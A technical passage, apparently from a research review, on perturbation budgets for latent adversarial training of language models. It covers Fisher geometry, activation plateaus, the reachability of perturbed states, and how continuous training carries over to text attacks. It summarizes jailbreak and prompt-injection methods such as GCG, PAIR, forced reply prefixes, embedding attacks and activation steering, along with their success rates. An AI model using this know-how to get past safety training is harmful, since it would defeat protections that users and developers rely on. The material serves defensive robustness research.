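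They applied this to image pixels, to sparse concept vectors computed from images and to the image embeddings of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. None of these are activations of a language model. When classifying photographs of faces as smiling or not at σ = 0.5, they certified correct answers for 92% of images with shaped noise and 45% with round noise. But the same σ can mean very different amounts of noise in the two methods. In one example from the concept vectors at σ = 1, round noise moved the vector by 90 and shaped noise by only 5. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. Tests with noise of equal size suggested to them that much of the benefit comes from confining the noise to the neighbours' subspace, with a further gain from scaling it to the variance there.

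The certified ellipsoids are also small relative to the variation that defines them. With 100 noisy samples and a failure probability of 0.001, even a unanimous vote gives only p = 0.933 and a radius of 1.5σ. At σ = 1, the guarantee extends at most 1.5 whitened units, while the 500 neighbours typically lie about 22 units from their average. The guarantee therefore covers movements in directions that occur in real data, but only those much smaller than the differences between real images.

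## How much the output changes for a perturbation of a given length

The Mahalanobis norm measures how unusual a perturbation is, but not how much it changes the model's output. A move along a direction in which activations hardly vary is very unusual but has no effect if the later layers ignore that direction, while an ordinary move along a high-variance direction could change the answer if the later layers rely on it. For very small perturbations, a formula gives the change in output from the model itself, without reference data.

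### The pullback Fisher metric

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The KL divergence compares the probabilities p before a perturbation with the probabilities p′ after it:

KL(p ‖ p′) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p′(y) )

The sum runs over all tokens y. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

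Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, derive how this divergence depends on a perturbation at an earlier layer. Write λ for the final activation and w(y) for the row of the output matrix that belongs to token y. The softmax function makes log p(y) equal to w(y)ᵀλ − A(λ), where A(λ) is the logarithm of Σ exp(w(y)ᵀλ). The derivation then has three steps:

1. If λ moves by Δ, substituting into the definition gives KL = A(λ + Δ) − A(λ) − ∇A(λ)ᵀΔ exactly.
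2. The gradient of A is w̄, the average row weighted by p. Its second derivative is the covariance of the rows under p, H = Σ p(y)(w(y) − w̄)(w(y) − w̄)ᵀ, which is the Fisher information of the output probabilities. The first-order terms cancel, leaving KL ≈ ½ΔᵀHΔ.
3. A small perturbation δ at an earlier layer moves the final activation by about Jδ, where J is the Jacobian of all the layers in between.

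Substituting Jδ for Δ gives

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ

G is the pullback Fisher metric, which pulls the Fisher information of the output back to an earlier layer. If v is an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue γ, a perturbation of length ε along v changes the output by about ½γε² nats. The perturbations that change it by less than κ nats form an ellipsoid that extends √(2κ/γ) from its center along v.

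G depends on the prompt as well as the model. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one with probability p, and a perturbation changes the difference between their scores by s. The formula then reduces to ½p(1 − p)s². For s = 0.2, this is 0.005 nats if the tokens are equally likely, but only 0.0002 nats if one has a probability of 99%.

### Directions with almost no effect

Directions in which δᵀGδ is zero form the kernel of G. To first order, a perturbation along one of them leaves the output probabilities unchanged. When an adversary perturbs a whole prompt, many such directions must exist. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues point out in *Prompt Geometry* (2026) that the prompt affects the next token only through one final activation. If that activation has 4,096 coordinates, at most 4,096 independent directions can affect the output to first order. A 100-token prompt has 409,600 independent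 directions, so at least 99% of them have no first-order effect.

This count applies to a single output token. Each further token can make up to 4,096 more directions matter, so an adversary seeking a long harmful completion has more directions to use.

For a perturbation of one token's activation, very small eigenvalues matter more than eigenvalues that are exactly zero. The residual stream carries even the radial part of a perturbation past each normalization, so the kernel doesn't grow with the number of normalizations. Wang and colleagues therefore describe most of the insensitive directions as nearly null. Even along an exactly null direction, only small perturbations can be relied on to leave the output nearly unchanged, because a direction in the kernel at one point may not be in the kernel a short distance away.

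### Measurements in three models

Wang and colleagues computed G exactly for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 coordinates. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096 each, they estimated the 50 leading eigenvectors of G. They summarize the eigenvalues by an effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of each eigenvalue's share of their sum. It equals the number of coordinates if all eigenvalues are equal, and is close to 1 if one eigenvalue makes up nearly all of the sum. The table gives medians.

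| Model | Layer | Effective rank of G | Share of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 Small | 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% |
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 4.3 | 0.10% |
| Llama-3-8B | 16 | 5.6 | 0.14% |
| Llama-3-8B | 24 | 4.5 | 0.11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 3.2 | 0.08% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18 | 4.5 | 0.11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 | 6.1 | 0.15% |

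The method caps the estimates for the larger models at 50, which exaggerates their difference from GPT-2 Small, but values between 3 and 6 are still far below that cap. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* also reports an effective rank that rises with depth and stays far below the number of coordinates. In its experiments, the difference in harm between perturbations along sensitive and insensitive directions typically grew toward the later layers.

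An L2 norm would measure output change correctly if G were a multiple of the identity matrix, but at every layer of GPT-2 Small, even the best-fitting multiple has a relative error above 97%. The ratio of G's largest eigenvalue to its smallest is between 49 million and 95 million, so the ellipsoid of equal output change is roughly 7,000 to 10,000 times as long in its longest direction as in its shortest.

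### Steering with and without the metric

To test whether G matters for perturbations of practical size, Wang and colleagues used it for activation steering. They changed a predicted verb form, for example from "run" to "runs", while trying to leave all other predictions alone. If q is the direction in which the score for the new form rises fastest, and ρ is the desired change in that score, the perturbation that disturbs the output least is

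δ = ρ G⁺q / (qᵀG⁺q)

where G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G, a substitute for the inverse when some eigenvalues are zero. Replacing G with the identity gives a Euclidean version, which moves along q itself.

They steered each prompt until the new verb form had a chosen share of the two forms' combined probability, from 30% to 90%. They then measured the off-target KL, which is the change in the relative probabilities of tokens not involved in the change of verb form. The Euclidean version's off-target KL was higher by a median factor of 1.30 on GPT-2 Small, 1.79 on Llama-3-8B and 2.45 on Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two larger models cover only early and middle layers. Three quarters of the way through those models, where the estimated eigenvalues are closer together, the difference was not significant.

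The factor for Qwen3-8B comes from a minority of cases, because the comparison includes only cases where both versions reached the target. The Euclidean version reached 23% to 36% of the targets, depending on the layer, and the Fisher version reached 68% to 75%.

The Fisher steps disturbed the rest of the output less than the Euclidean steps did, even though they were longer. Each Fisher step had a fixed component along q and an added component at right angles to it. For the same component along q, the Fisher steps were 3.3 times as long as the Euclidean ones on GPT-2 Small and twice as long on the larger models.

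A limit on δᵀGδ would be a poor replacement for the L2 limit in latent adversarial training. A tight limit allows only perturbations that barely change the output, so they can't cause a failure worth training against, and under a loose limit the approximation behind G no longer holds. G is better suited to describing an existing L2 ball, by identifying the few directions in which a perturbation of length ε noticeably changes the output.

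### Where the local approximation fails

The approximation can fail even if all the remaining layers are perfectly linear. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 99% and complies with probability 1%. To make the two equally likely, a perturbation has to change the difference between their scores by 4.6. The quadratic formula predicts a KL divergence of 0.10 nats for this change, but the true value is 0.64. G is small in this direction because the model is confident, and it poorly predicts how much the output changes under larger perturbations.

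A targeted adversary can follow a strong gradient in a direction where G predicts little change in the output. Its loss, the negative log probability of the harmful answer, falls at a rate of 0.99 per unit of score difference at the starting point, while the corresponding entry of the Fisher information is only 0.0099.

The KL divergence from the model's own prediction is at its minimum when δ is zero, so its expansion in δ has no linear term, while the loss on a particular answer usually has one. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* found that the quadratic formula predicted changes in KL well for perturbations of moderate size. For ordinary training loss, the linear term alone did about as well as both terms together, and the quadratic term alone did much worse.

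Recomputing the metric along the way can partly correct for its local nature. Cavanagh and colleagues took 200 messages to a fictional bank's chatbot and made 50 single-token rewordings of each. Replacing a token is a large jump in embedding space, so they added up the metric along the straight line from the original message x to the reworded one:

length = ∫₀¹ √( δᵀG(x + tδ)δ ) dt

In Qwen3-0.6B, the average rank correlation between this length and the actual change in the output was 0.84, compared with 0.21 for Euclidean distance. The integral did better for all 200 messages. Cavanagh and colleagues tested only this model and GPT-2 Small because the method needs about 1.5 million Jacobian products per model.

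### Plateaus around real activations

In perturbation experiments, the output hardly changes for some distance and then changes abruptly, a pattern that G at the starting point can't predict. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran GPT-2 Small on 10-token texts and rotated the last token's activation after the first layer in random directions, keeping its length fixed. The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When they started from a synthetic activation drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately.

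A perturbation has to be at least 64% as long as the activation to turn it by 40°. The budget of 6 for an activation of length 100 allows a turn of at most 3.4°. If other models have plateaus of similar width, almost every perturbation within that budget would leave the output unchanged, and an adversary would have to find the unusual directions in which the plateau is much narrower.

The proposed explanation is error correction. In this theory, a network stores more features than it has coordinates, so features slightly interfere with each other and the network has to suppress the resulting noise. A random perturbation adds a little noise to many features, and the later layers remove it. The data fit this theory, but Heimersheim and Mendel acknowledge that the explanation could be more trivial, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on activations unlike those it normally produces.

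### Stable regions in larger models

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real activation to another instead of in a random direction. They took the last token's activations A and B from two prompts after the first layer, ran the first prompt again with that activation replaced by

A + α(B − A)

and repeated this for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For each value they measured how far the last layer's activation had moved from its original position. They did this for 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token prompts in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Qwen2 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion.

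The typical curve is flat near both ends with a steep jump between them. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activation space contains stable regions, within which the output changes little, separated by narrow boundaries. For example, "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very" lie in different regions of Qwen2-0.5B. Prompts with similar meanings, such as two sentences about a dusty book that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines instead. The researchers take this to mean that both activations lie in the same region. The contrast was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models, possibly because those models distinguish even similar prompts.

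The boundaries become sharper with model size and training. In randomly initialized models the curves are close to straight lines, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the regions. The sharpening levels off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. Two-dimensional slices through OLMo-7B's activation space show a smooth gradient before training and distinct regions later, some of which appear to split as training continues.

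Most of these results are for perturbations after the first layer. In Qwen2-1.5B, Janiak and colleagues also interpolated after layer 7 and found a smoother curve that still had a clear jump near the middle. They saw similar behaviour in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

Because boundaries are sharp, a slight increase in ε can add perturbations in a given direction that change the model's behaviour when none of the smaller ones did. If boundaries keep sharpening with scale, a test at a small ε will reveal less and less about slightly larger values. The experiments also measured the output at only one position, which understates the risk for long replies. If a perturbation had an independent 1% chance of changing each token, a 100-token reply would have a 63% chance of at least one change.

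### Which parts of the network create plateaus

Experiments on GPT-2 Large in 2025 traced the plateaus to the MLP blocks. Each experiment interpolated between the activations from two prompts that differed only in the last token, and recorded the result at every later layer. Each layer flattened the plateaus and sharpened the boundary a little more. Earlier layers had a stronger effect than later ones when the number of layers between interpolation and recording was the same.

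The experimenters froze the outputs of either the attention blocks or the MLP blocks at their average over the interpolation. Freezing the attention outputs made little difference, but freezing the MLP outputs removed the plateaus completely. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm gave nearly identical curves, so normalization isn't essential to the plateaus. However, that version started as an ordinary model with LayerNorm, so normalization may still matter when plateaus first form.

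These results help explain why perturbations of the same angle have unequal effects at different layers. An early perturbation is followed by more MLP blocks that can move the activation back toward its original value.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B. They moved an activation around a circle centred on the origin and measured how fast the output of a later layer changed. Real activations lay in basins where the output changed slowly, and it changed fastest about 90° away.

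Finlayson and colleagues then drew circles through pairs of activations. They found a barrier, a stretch where the output changed quickly, between two real activations but not between two synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. Both synthetic activations appeared to lie in one basin. The height of the barrier alone distinguished real pairs from synthetic pairs almost perfectly. For most of these tests, they removed all context except the start-of-text marker to isolate the effect of the MLP blocks.

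The synthetic activations behaved differently here than in GPT-2 Small, where the output began to change as soon as Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed them. The two studies measured different outputs in different models, so they don't necessarily conflict. In both, the covariance didn't capture whatever makes real activations stable. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) built more elaborate synthetic activations from features that a sparse autoencoder had learned, but these also lacked plateaus like those around real activations.

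The basins can also help set the strength of a perturbation for each input. When steering a model from English to Chinese, Finlayson and colleagues pushed each activation just far enough to reach the basin for Chinese. Compared with a fixed strength, this produced 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones.

### Random, data-derived and optimized directions

For small perturbations, G makes it possible to compare directions at equal length. Isotropic noise, which is equally likely to point in any direction, changes the output by an average of

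½ε² tr(G)/d

where tr(G) is the sum of the eigenvalues and d is the number of coordinates. Noise with the same covariance Σ as the activations, scaled to a mean squared length of ε², changes it by an average of

½ε² tr(GΣ)/tr(Σ)

The output changes more if activations vary most in directions to which the output is sensitive. A perturbation of length ε in the most harmful direction changes the output by ½ε²γ, where γ is the largest eigenvalue of G.

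The largest eigenvalue of G is at least the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the effective rank, so the measurements of G give a lower bound on the gap between random and worst-case perturbations. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 coordinates and an effective rank of 18.2, a perturbation in the worst direction changes the output at least 42 times as much as isotropic noise of the same length does on average. Because the change grows with the square of the length, a perturbation in that direction can have the same effect as the noise at less than a sixth of the length. At layer 11, the worst direction changes the output at least 6 times as much as the noise does on average.

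Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared several kinds of direction. They perturbed every token at the input to layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and averaged the KL divergence over about two million tokens of text.

| Direction | Construction | Effect at equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | any direction equally likely | smallest |
| Covariance-matched mixture | difference between two synthetic activations | larger than isotropic |
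| Real mixture | difference between two unrelated real activations | about the same as covariance-matched mixture |
| Real difference | from the original activation toward another real one | larger than real mixture |
| Autoencoder feature | direction of one learned feature | larger than isotropic; above or below covariance-matched mixture, depending on the autoencoder |

The result in the fourth row revealed a flaw in earlier work. Heimersheim and Mendel had found that GPT-2 is more sensitive to moves toward another real activation than to moves toward a synthetic one. But moving toward any other activation also subtracts the original one, which itself has a large effect. When Lee and Heimersheim removed this effect by using mixtures, the difference in sensitivity between real and synthetic activations almost disappeared. Heimersheim and Mendel's post now includes a note expressing less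 confidence in the original result.

### Errors of sparse autoencoders

The same choice of baseline changed how researchers saw the errors of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a concept the model uses. The approximation is never exact, and the error is itself a perturbation whose length is easy to measure.

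In early 2024, a test on GPT-2 Small compared replacing residual stream activations with their autoencoder reconstructions and replacing them with random points at the same L2 distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the output probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, and the gap appeared at every layer. It persisted when the test replaced only a single token's activation, so it didn't come from errors compounding across the text. The autoencoders seemed to be systematically missing something the model uses.

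Lee and Heimersheim confirmed this result and then changed the noise. The random points in the original test were isotropic, so most of each perturbation was in directions where activations hardly vary. With covariance-matched or real mixtures of the same length, the KL divergence was generally much closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6, the two were nearly equal for autoencoders with different degrees of sparsity. The match varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why.

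Much of the apparent pathology therefore came from using isotropic noise as the baseline for a perturbation of that length. But perturbations with the same average effect can still differ in other ways, and autoencoder errors are far from random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. The activation does not predict covariance-matched noise that is independent of it.

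Random noise is therefore a weak test of a norm budget. A model can tolerate isotropic noise of length ε, yet its output can change several times as much under an error of the same length from an ordinary interpretability tool, even though nobody designed that error to do harm.

### Optimized attacks on activations

An adversary that searches for the right perturbation can change the output far more than either. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, optimized perturbations to the activations of a text's first few tokens, just after the embedding layer, to make the model continue the text with a sequence of tokens chosen in advance. In models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, changing the activation of a single token could determine up to about 100 tokens of output.

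The longest sequence an attacker could force grew in proportion to the number of tokens under attack:

t(max) = κfa/n

Here a is the number of attacked tokens, f is the fraction of their coordinates that the attacker controls, and n is the number of different texts on which the same perturbation has to work. The constant κ is specific to the model and roughly proportional to the number of coordinates per activation. Fort found that the attacker needed to control about 16 to 25 bits of the activation for each bit of output, across models that differed in size by two orders of magnitude. For an activation with 2,560 coordinates, a 16-bit number format and a vocabulary of 50,000, a ratio of 20 gives a κ of about 131 tokens.

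The attack didn't weaken noticeably when up to 100 tokens separated the attacked tokens from the output. In a model with 70 million parameters, the first token's activation could still determine about eight tokens of output after roughly 1,000 tokens of other text.

Fort also attacked the same small model by replacing input tokens. Forcing one output token took about eight replaced tokens, compared with 1/24 of one token's activation. But the two attacks were within a factor of two in strength per bit the attacker controlled. This supports Fort's view that activation attacks are strong mainly because an activation has many more possible values than a token.

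Fort's scaling law does not include ε, because it assumes the attacker can choose activation values freely, with no limit on the perturbation's norm. Its dependence on n, the number of examples that share a perturbation, is still relevant to a budget, because LAT usually fits a separate perturbation to each training example. Under the law, an adversary that has to use one perturbation for 100 examples can control only a hundredth as many output tokens in each as it could with a separate perturbation for each example.

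Fort expected adversarial training to change the ratio of input to output bits but did not test this. Finlayson and colleagues later found that a perturbation can be effective without coming from an optimizer. They steered Llama 3 8B Instruct along the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Moving one token's activation into the basin associated with refusal was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

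## Whether any input could produce the perturbed state

Fort's attacker could set an activation to any value, but a user can only supply text. Every text produces an activation for each of its tokens, but there are far more possible activations than texts, so some activations are not reachable, meaning that no input produces them. If the norm bound is large enough, an adversary that perturbs activations can imitate any input and can also create unreachable states, which makes its task a relaxation of the text attacker's. Under a tighter bound, robustness to perturbed activations implies robustness to text attacks only under certain conditions.

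### When robustness carries over

Let f(x) be the activations of all the tokens of input x at the chosen layer, and let g be the rest of the model. For another input x′ with the same number of tokens, set δ = f(x′) − f(x). Then

g(f(x′)) = g(f(x) + δ)

so perturbing x by δ gives exactly the model's output on x′. If the budget permits δ, and the model behaves safely at every point in the ball around f(x), then it behaves safely on x′.

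After the embedding layer, changing one word changes the activations of that token and all later ones, so a perturbation can reproduce the change only if the norm bound allows all of these shifts together. A shift of length 3 at each of 100 tokens is within a limit of 6 per token, but its total Euclidean length is 30, which exceeds a limit of 6 on the whole prompt.

The adversary must also be able to perturb every position where the activations differ. Sheshadri and colleagues' adversary perturbs only the prompt. By layer 8, attention has already copied information from the prompt into the reply tokens, so a different prompt shifts their activations too. Perturbing the prompt tokens at layer 8 alone can't reproduce that shift exactly, however large ε is. This problem doesn't arise at the embedding, because a token's embedding doesn't depend on the other tokens.

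Jailbreaks often add text, which gives f(x′) more rows than f(x), so f(x′) − f(x) is undefined. The argument still works if x is padded with harmless filler of the same length and in the same place as the added text, but the model then has to be safe throughout the ball around the padded prompt's activations.

The last premise, safety on the whole ball, is the hardest to establish. Gradient search can find a failure in the ball but can't prove that none exists. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) recommends reporting failed text attacks with the search procedure used, and not as evidence of robustness against a continuous adversary. A certificate would provide the missing proof, but *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes certified robustness for large generative models as comparatively underexplored. Testing directly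 on text is also difficult. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats Nicholas Carlini's observation that it is unclear how to check whether a model is robust to text jailbreaks, since finding adversarial text is a hard search problem.

Even a proven failure inside the ball doesn't show that any text causes it. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) tested models on 572 harmful requests. Forcing the reply to begin with "Here" raised the compliance of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 4% to 93%. A version trained with LAT complied with none of the requests, with or without this attack, but steering its activations raised compliance to 91%. Vulnerability to perturbed activations is therefore a poor guide to vulnerability to a particular text attack. The result doesn't show that LAT failed inside its own ball, because steering doesn't have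 to respect the budget used in training.

### Why almost no perturbed state is reachable

Casper and colleagues attribute unreachable states to the layers, whose mappings they say are typically not surjective, meaning that some outputs have no corresponding input. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove the opposite for layers that normalize only the input of each block. Such a layer turns h into h + b(N(h)), where N is the normalization and b is the attention or MLP block. To produce a chosen output y, it needs an input that satisfies

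h = y − b(N(h))

Normalization limits the size of the vectors the block processes, so the block's output never exceeds some length B. The right-hand side therefore maps the ball of radius ‖y‖ + B around the origin into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map of a ball into itself leaves at least one point unchanged, and that point is the required input. The proof extends to whole sequences and to stacks of layers. As an illustration, Jiang and Haghtalab found input vectors from which GPT-2's last layer decoded a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published long after the model was trained.

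In these models, some states are unreachable because text consists of discrete tokens. For any set of activations at layer 8, there are input vectors that produce it, but those vectors are almost never the embeddings of actual tokens.

Mishra and colleagues prove that adding a random vector to a prompt's activations almost surely creates a state that no prompt produces. A model's context window allows only a finite number of prompts, so the reachable states are isolated points with no volume. The result also holds for the usual steering vectors, which are differences between average activations. Someone could choose a vector that exactly reproduces another prompt's activation at one token, but the two runs would almost surely diverge at the next token. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, without quantization.

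Exact reachability is too strict a standard for judging a budget. The reachable states occupy zero volume in a ball of any size, so almost every perturbation leads to an unreachable state, even when the budget is far too small to affect the output. The distance from the perturbed state to the nearest reachable one is a more useful measure. Mishra and colleagues leave that question for future work.

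Staying within a norm budget at each token doesn't guarantee that any prompt could produce the whole perturbed state either. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different last-token activations. The activation at token 6 therefore identifies the whole text up to that point. If an adversary takes the activation at token 5 from one prompt and the activation at token 6 from an unrelated one, each is reachable alone, but no prompt produces both.

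### Distances between token embeddings

At the embedding layer, the reachable states are a list with one vector per token in the vocabulary: 32,000 in Mistral-7B and about 128,000 in Llama-3.1-8B. If two token vectors have length r and the cosine between them is c, the distance between them is

r√(2 − 2c)

which is about 1.4r when they are nearly at right angles.

Suppose token vectors have length 1. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) uses a budget of 0.05 per token, which covers about 3.5% of the distance to a typical other token. Two LAT studies applied a radius of 6 at the embedding. As a per-token limit, that radius would contain the entire vocabulary, because no two vectors of length 1 are more than 2 apart. The comparison doesn't depend much on the assumed length. A radius of 6 contains every token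 if all the vectors are shorter than 3, and a radius of 0.05 excludes tokens at right angles if the vectors are longer than about 0.035.

*Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that perturbations small enough to leave the visible text of a prompt unchanged can still jailbreak a model. A small ball around a prompt's embeddings can therefore contain failures even if it contains no other prompt's embeddings.

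### Distances between activations in deeper layers

After the first layer of GPT-2 Small, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.42 between real activations, measured after subtracting a common offset. Two such activations of equal length r are

r√(2 − 2 × 0.42) ≈ 1.08r

apart. A budget of 10% of r covers less than a tenth of this distance. For one activation to lie within 10% of the other, their cosine similarity would have to be at least 0.995.

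A relative budget is normally a fraction of the activation's full length, without subtracting an offset. In the same experiments, activations had a typical length of about 56, and the average distance between them was about 40. A 10% budget is then about 5.6, or 14% of that distance. By either calculation, the ball excludes the activations of typical unrelated texts.

Some prompts produce activations that are much closer together. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two last-token activations was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the last layer. A ball with ε = 6 around either activation in one of these pairs therefore contains at least one other reachable state. But these are the closest of billions of pairs, and the prompts probably overlap in meaning. The ball includes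 a real failure only if it contains the activation of a prompt on which the model behaves differently. How far a trigger or a jailbreak moves the activations has to be measured case by case.

Mishra and colleagues also searched for prompts that match steered activations, using SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that reconstructs a prompt by trying vocabulary tokens at each position until the activation matches. On ordinary activations from three small models, SipIt recovered every prompt. On steered activations, it failed at the first token because no token came close. When the researchers accepted the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

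SipIt considers only prompts of the original length, so the researchers also tried placing up to 64 examples of answered harmful requests before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, the model often stopped refusing, yet its activations were farther from the steered ones than with no examples. Mishra and colleagues conclude that steering and adding examples produce similar behaviour by different internal means. The distances alone don't prove this, because a long prefix changes activations in many ways unrelated to refusal. It could move them along the steering direction and still leave them farther away overall.

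### How models respond to synthetic activations

The gap would matter less if later layers treated unreachable states just like reachable ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* tested this by moving real activations toward four kinds of target, in 100 steps of length 0.5, and recording where the final layer's activation changed fastest. Two of these kinds combined features from a sparse autoencoder. The simpler kind replaced each active feature with an equally rare one. The structured kind also preserved the angles between the strongest feature and the others.

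| Target | Average distance moved at the steepest change |
|---|---|
| Another real activation | 20.6 |
| Structured feature combination | 21.7 |
| Simple feature combination | 24.8 |
| Random point with the same mean and covariance | 26.2 |

The model is more sensitive to movement toward real activations, and the structured combinations imitate them best. Part of the difference between the structured and simple combinations is because the simple ones were farther from the starting point, and it shrank when the step size was proportional to the distance. Lee and Heimersheim's objection applies here too, since moving toward any target also removes the original activation.

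All four distances are several times the 10% budget of 5.6, which fits the earlier evidence for stable regions around real activations. Synthetic activations have less pronounced plateaus, so an adversary that reaches states like them may be exploiting weaker error correction than the model has on real text. If so, training would partly address a problem that users can't cause.

### From continuous training to text attacks

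Continuous adversarial training perturbs token embeddings instead of searching for adversarial text, so it needs far less compute. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux and Günnemann, 2024) reports that the resulting robustness can extend to text attacks. Fu and Wang trained six models this way, with ε = 0.05 per token. The table gives success rates before and after training for two of their six text attacks: GCG, which searches for a suffix, and PAIR, which uses another language model to rewrite the request. The win rate measures the quality of ordinary answers against a reference model's.

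| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

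Training on continuous perturbations clearly helped against text attacks, though it didn't stop them. Some of the improvement may come from general damage to the model, since a model that answers everything worse also complies worse with harmful requests. Mistral-7B, for example, lost most of its ordinary quality, but Qwen2.5-7B kept most of its quality and still became much harder to attack.

The relaxation argument doesn't explain this success. A suffix adds tokens, and a rewritten request replaces many of them, so neither is likely to lie in a ball of radius 0.05 around the original prompt. Fu and Wang offer a different explanation, based on a simplified transformer without softmax that learns linear regression from N examples in its prompt. If an attacker shifts M of the examples by up to ρ each, the expected error satisfies

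error ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σᵢ σᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, the factors by which it stretches different directions. For a given embedding matrix, a larger ε in training lowers this upper bound. However, the inputs in this model are continuous vectors. If the embedding matrix has full rank, some input produces every possible embedding, so the theorem leaves out the gap between embeddings and text.

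Results on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI system reads, are less favourable. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) added ten trainable vectors to the injected text in each training example, starting from the embeddings of common words such as "the" and "and". An adversary adjusted the vectors for five or ten steps to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct obey the injection. At the learning rate used, ten steps could move each vector by only about 0.3. The experiments covered six set-ups, combining three placements of the vectors with the two step counts.

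After training, injections succeeded in 2.2% to 7.0% of cases, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text injections alone. Training with ten steps gave more protection than training with five but did more damage. When the vectors were placed between sentences, accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, was 45.2% with five steps and 25.9% with ten. Chen and colleagues switched to text attacks for their other experiments, partly because real attackers supply text.

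The continuous method may have worked better than these success rates suggest, because the benchmark's injections weren't adapted to each model. Training on strong text attacks with the same loss function also gave a slightly worse result than 1.8% on this benchmark, at 2.3%, yet it reduced the success of three adaptive attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5. The continuous set-ups might likewise have done better against adaptive attacks, but the models would still have lost general ability.

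### Keeping perturbations near real activations

Clipping to the batch's range, as Casper and colleagues do, limits each coordinate separately, so it can't exclude unusual combinations of ordinary values. In the earlier example of two correlated coordinates, the standard deviation is 10 along one diagonal and 0.1 along the other. If both coordinates range from −20 to 20 in the batch, a move of 1 from the centre along the narrow diagonal changes each coordinate by 0.7, so clipping doesn't affect it, although the move is ten standard deviations long. Clipping also allows the corner at (20, −20), which is 283 standard deviations from the centre along the same diagonal.

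Clipping also does not ensure that the activations of different tokens could occur in the same prompt. It can exclude reachable states too, because an input unlike any in the batch may produce a value outside the batch's range.

Other methods, such as the Mahalanobis limit of Vogels and colleagues, compare the activation as a whole with observed ones. Dalili and colleagues use a support gate, which weakens or cancels steering on unfamiliar prompts. It compares the prompt's activation with stored examples of desired and undesired behaviour, giving each example a weight that includes the factor

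exp(−d² / 2b)

where d is the angle between the two activations and b sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The gate multiplies the total weights of the two groups and ranks the result against those of familiar prompts. Since it examines the activation before steering, it determines whether to perturb a prompt, but not whether the perturbed state is realistic. To use such a score in LAT, a developer would have to apply it to the perturbed activation during the search. Like whitening, a strict threshold could then exclude the unfamiliar but reachable states that a secret trigger produces.

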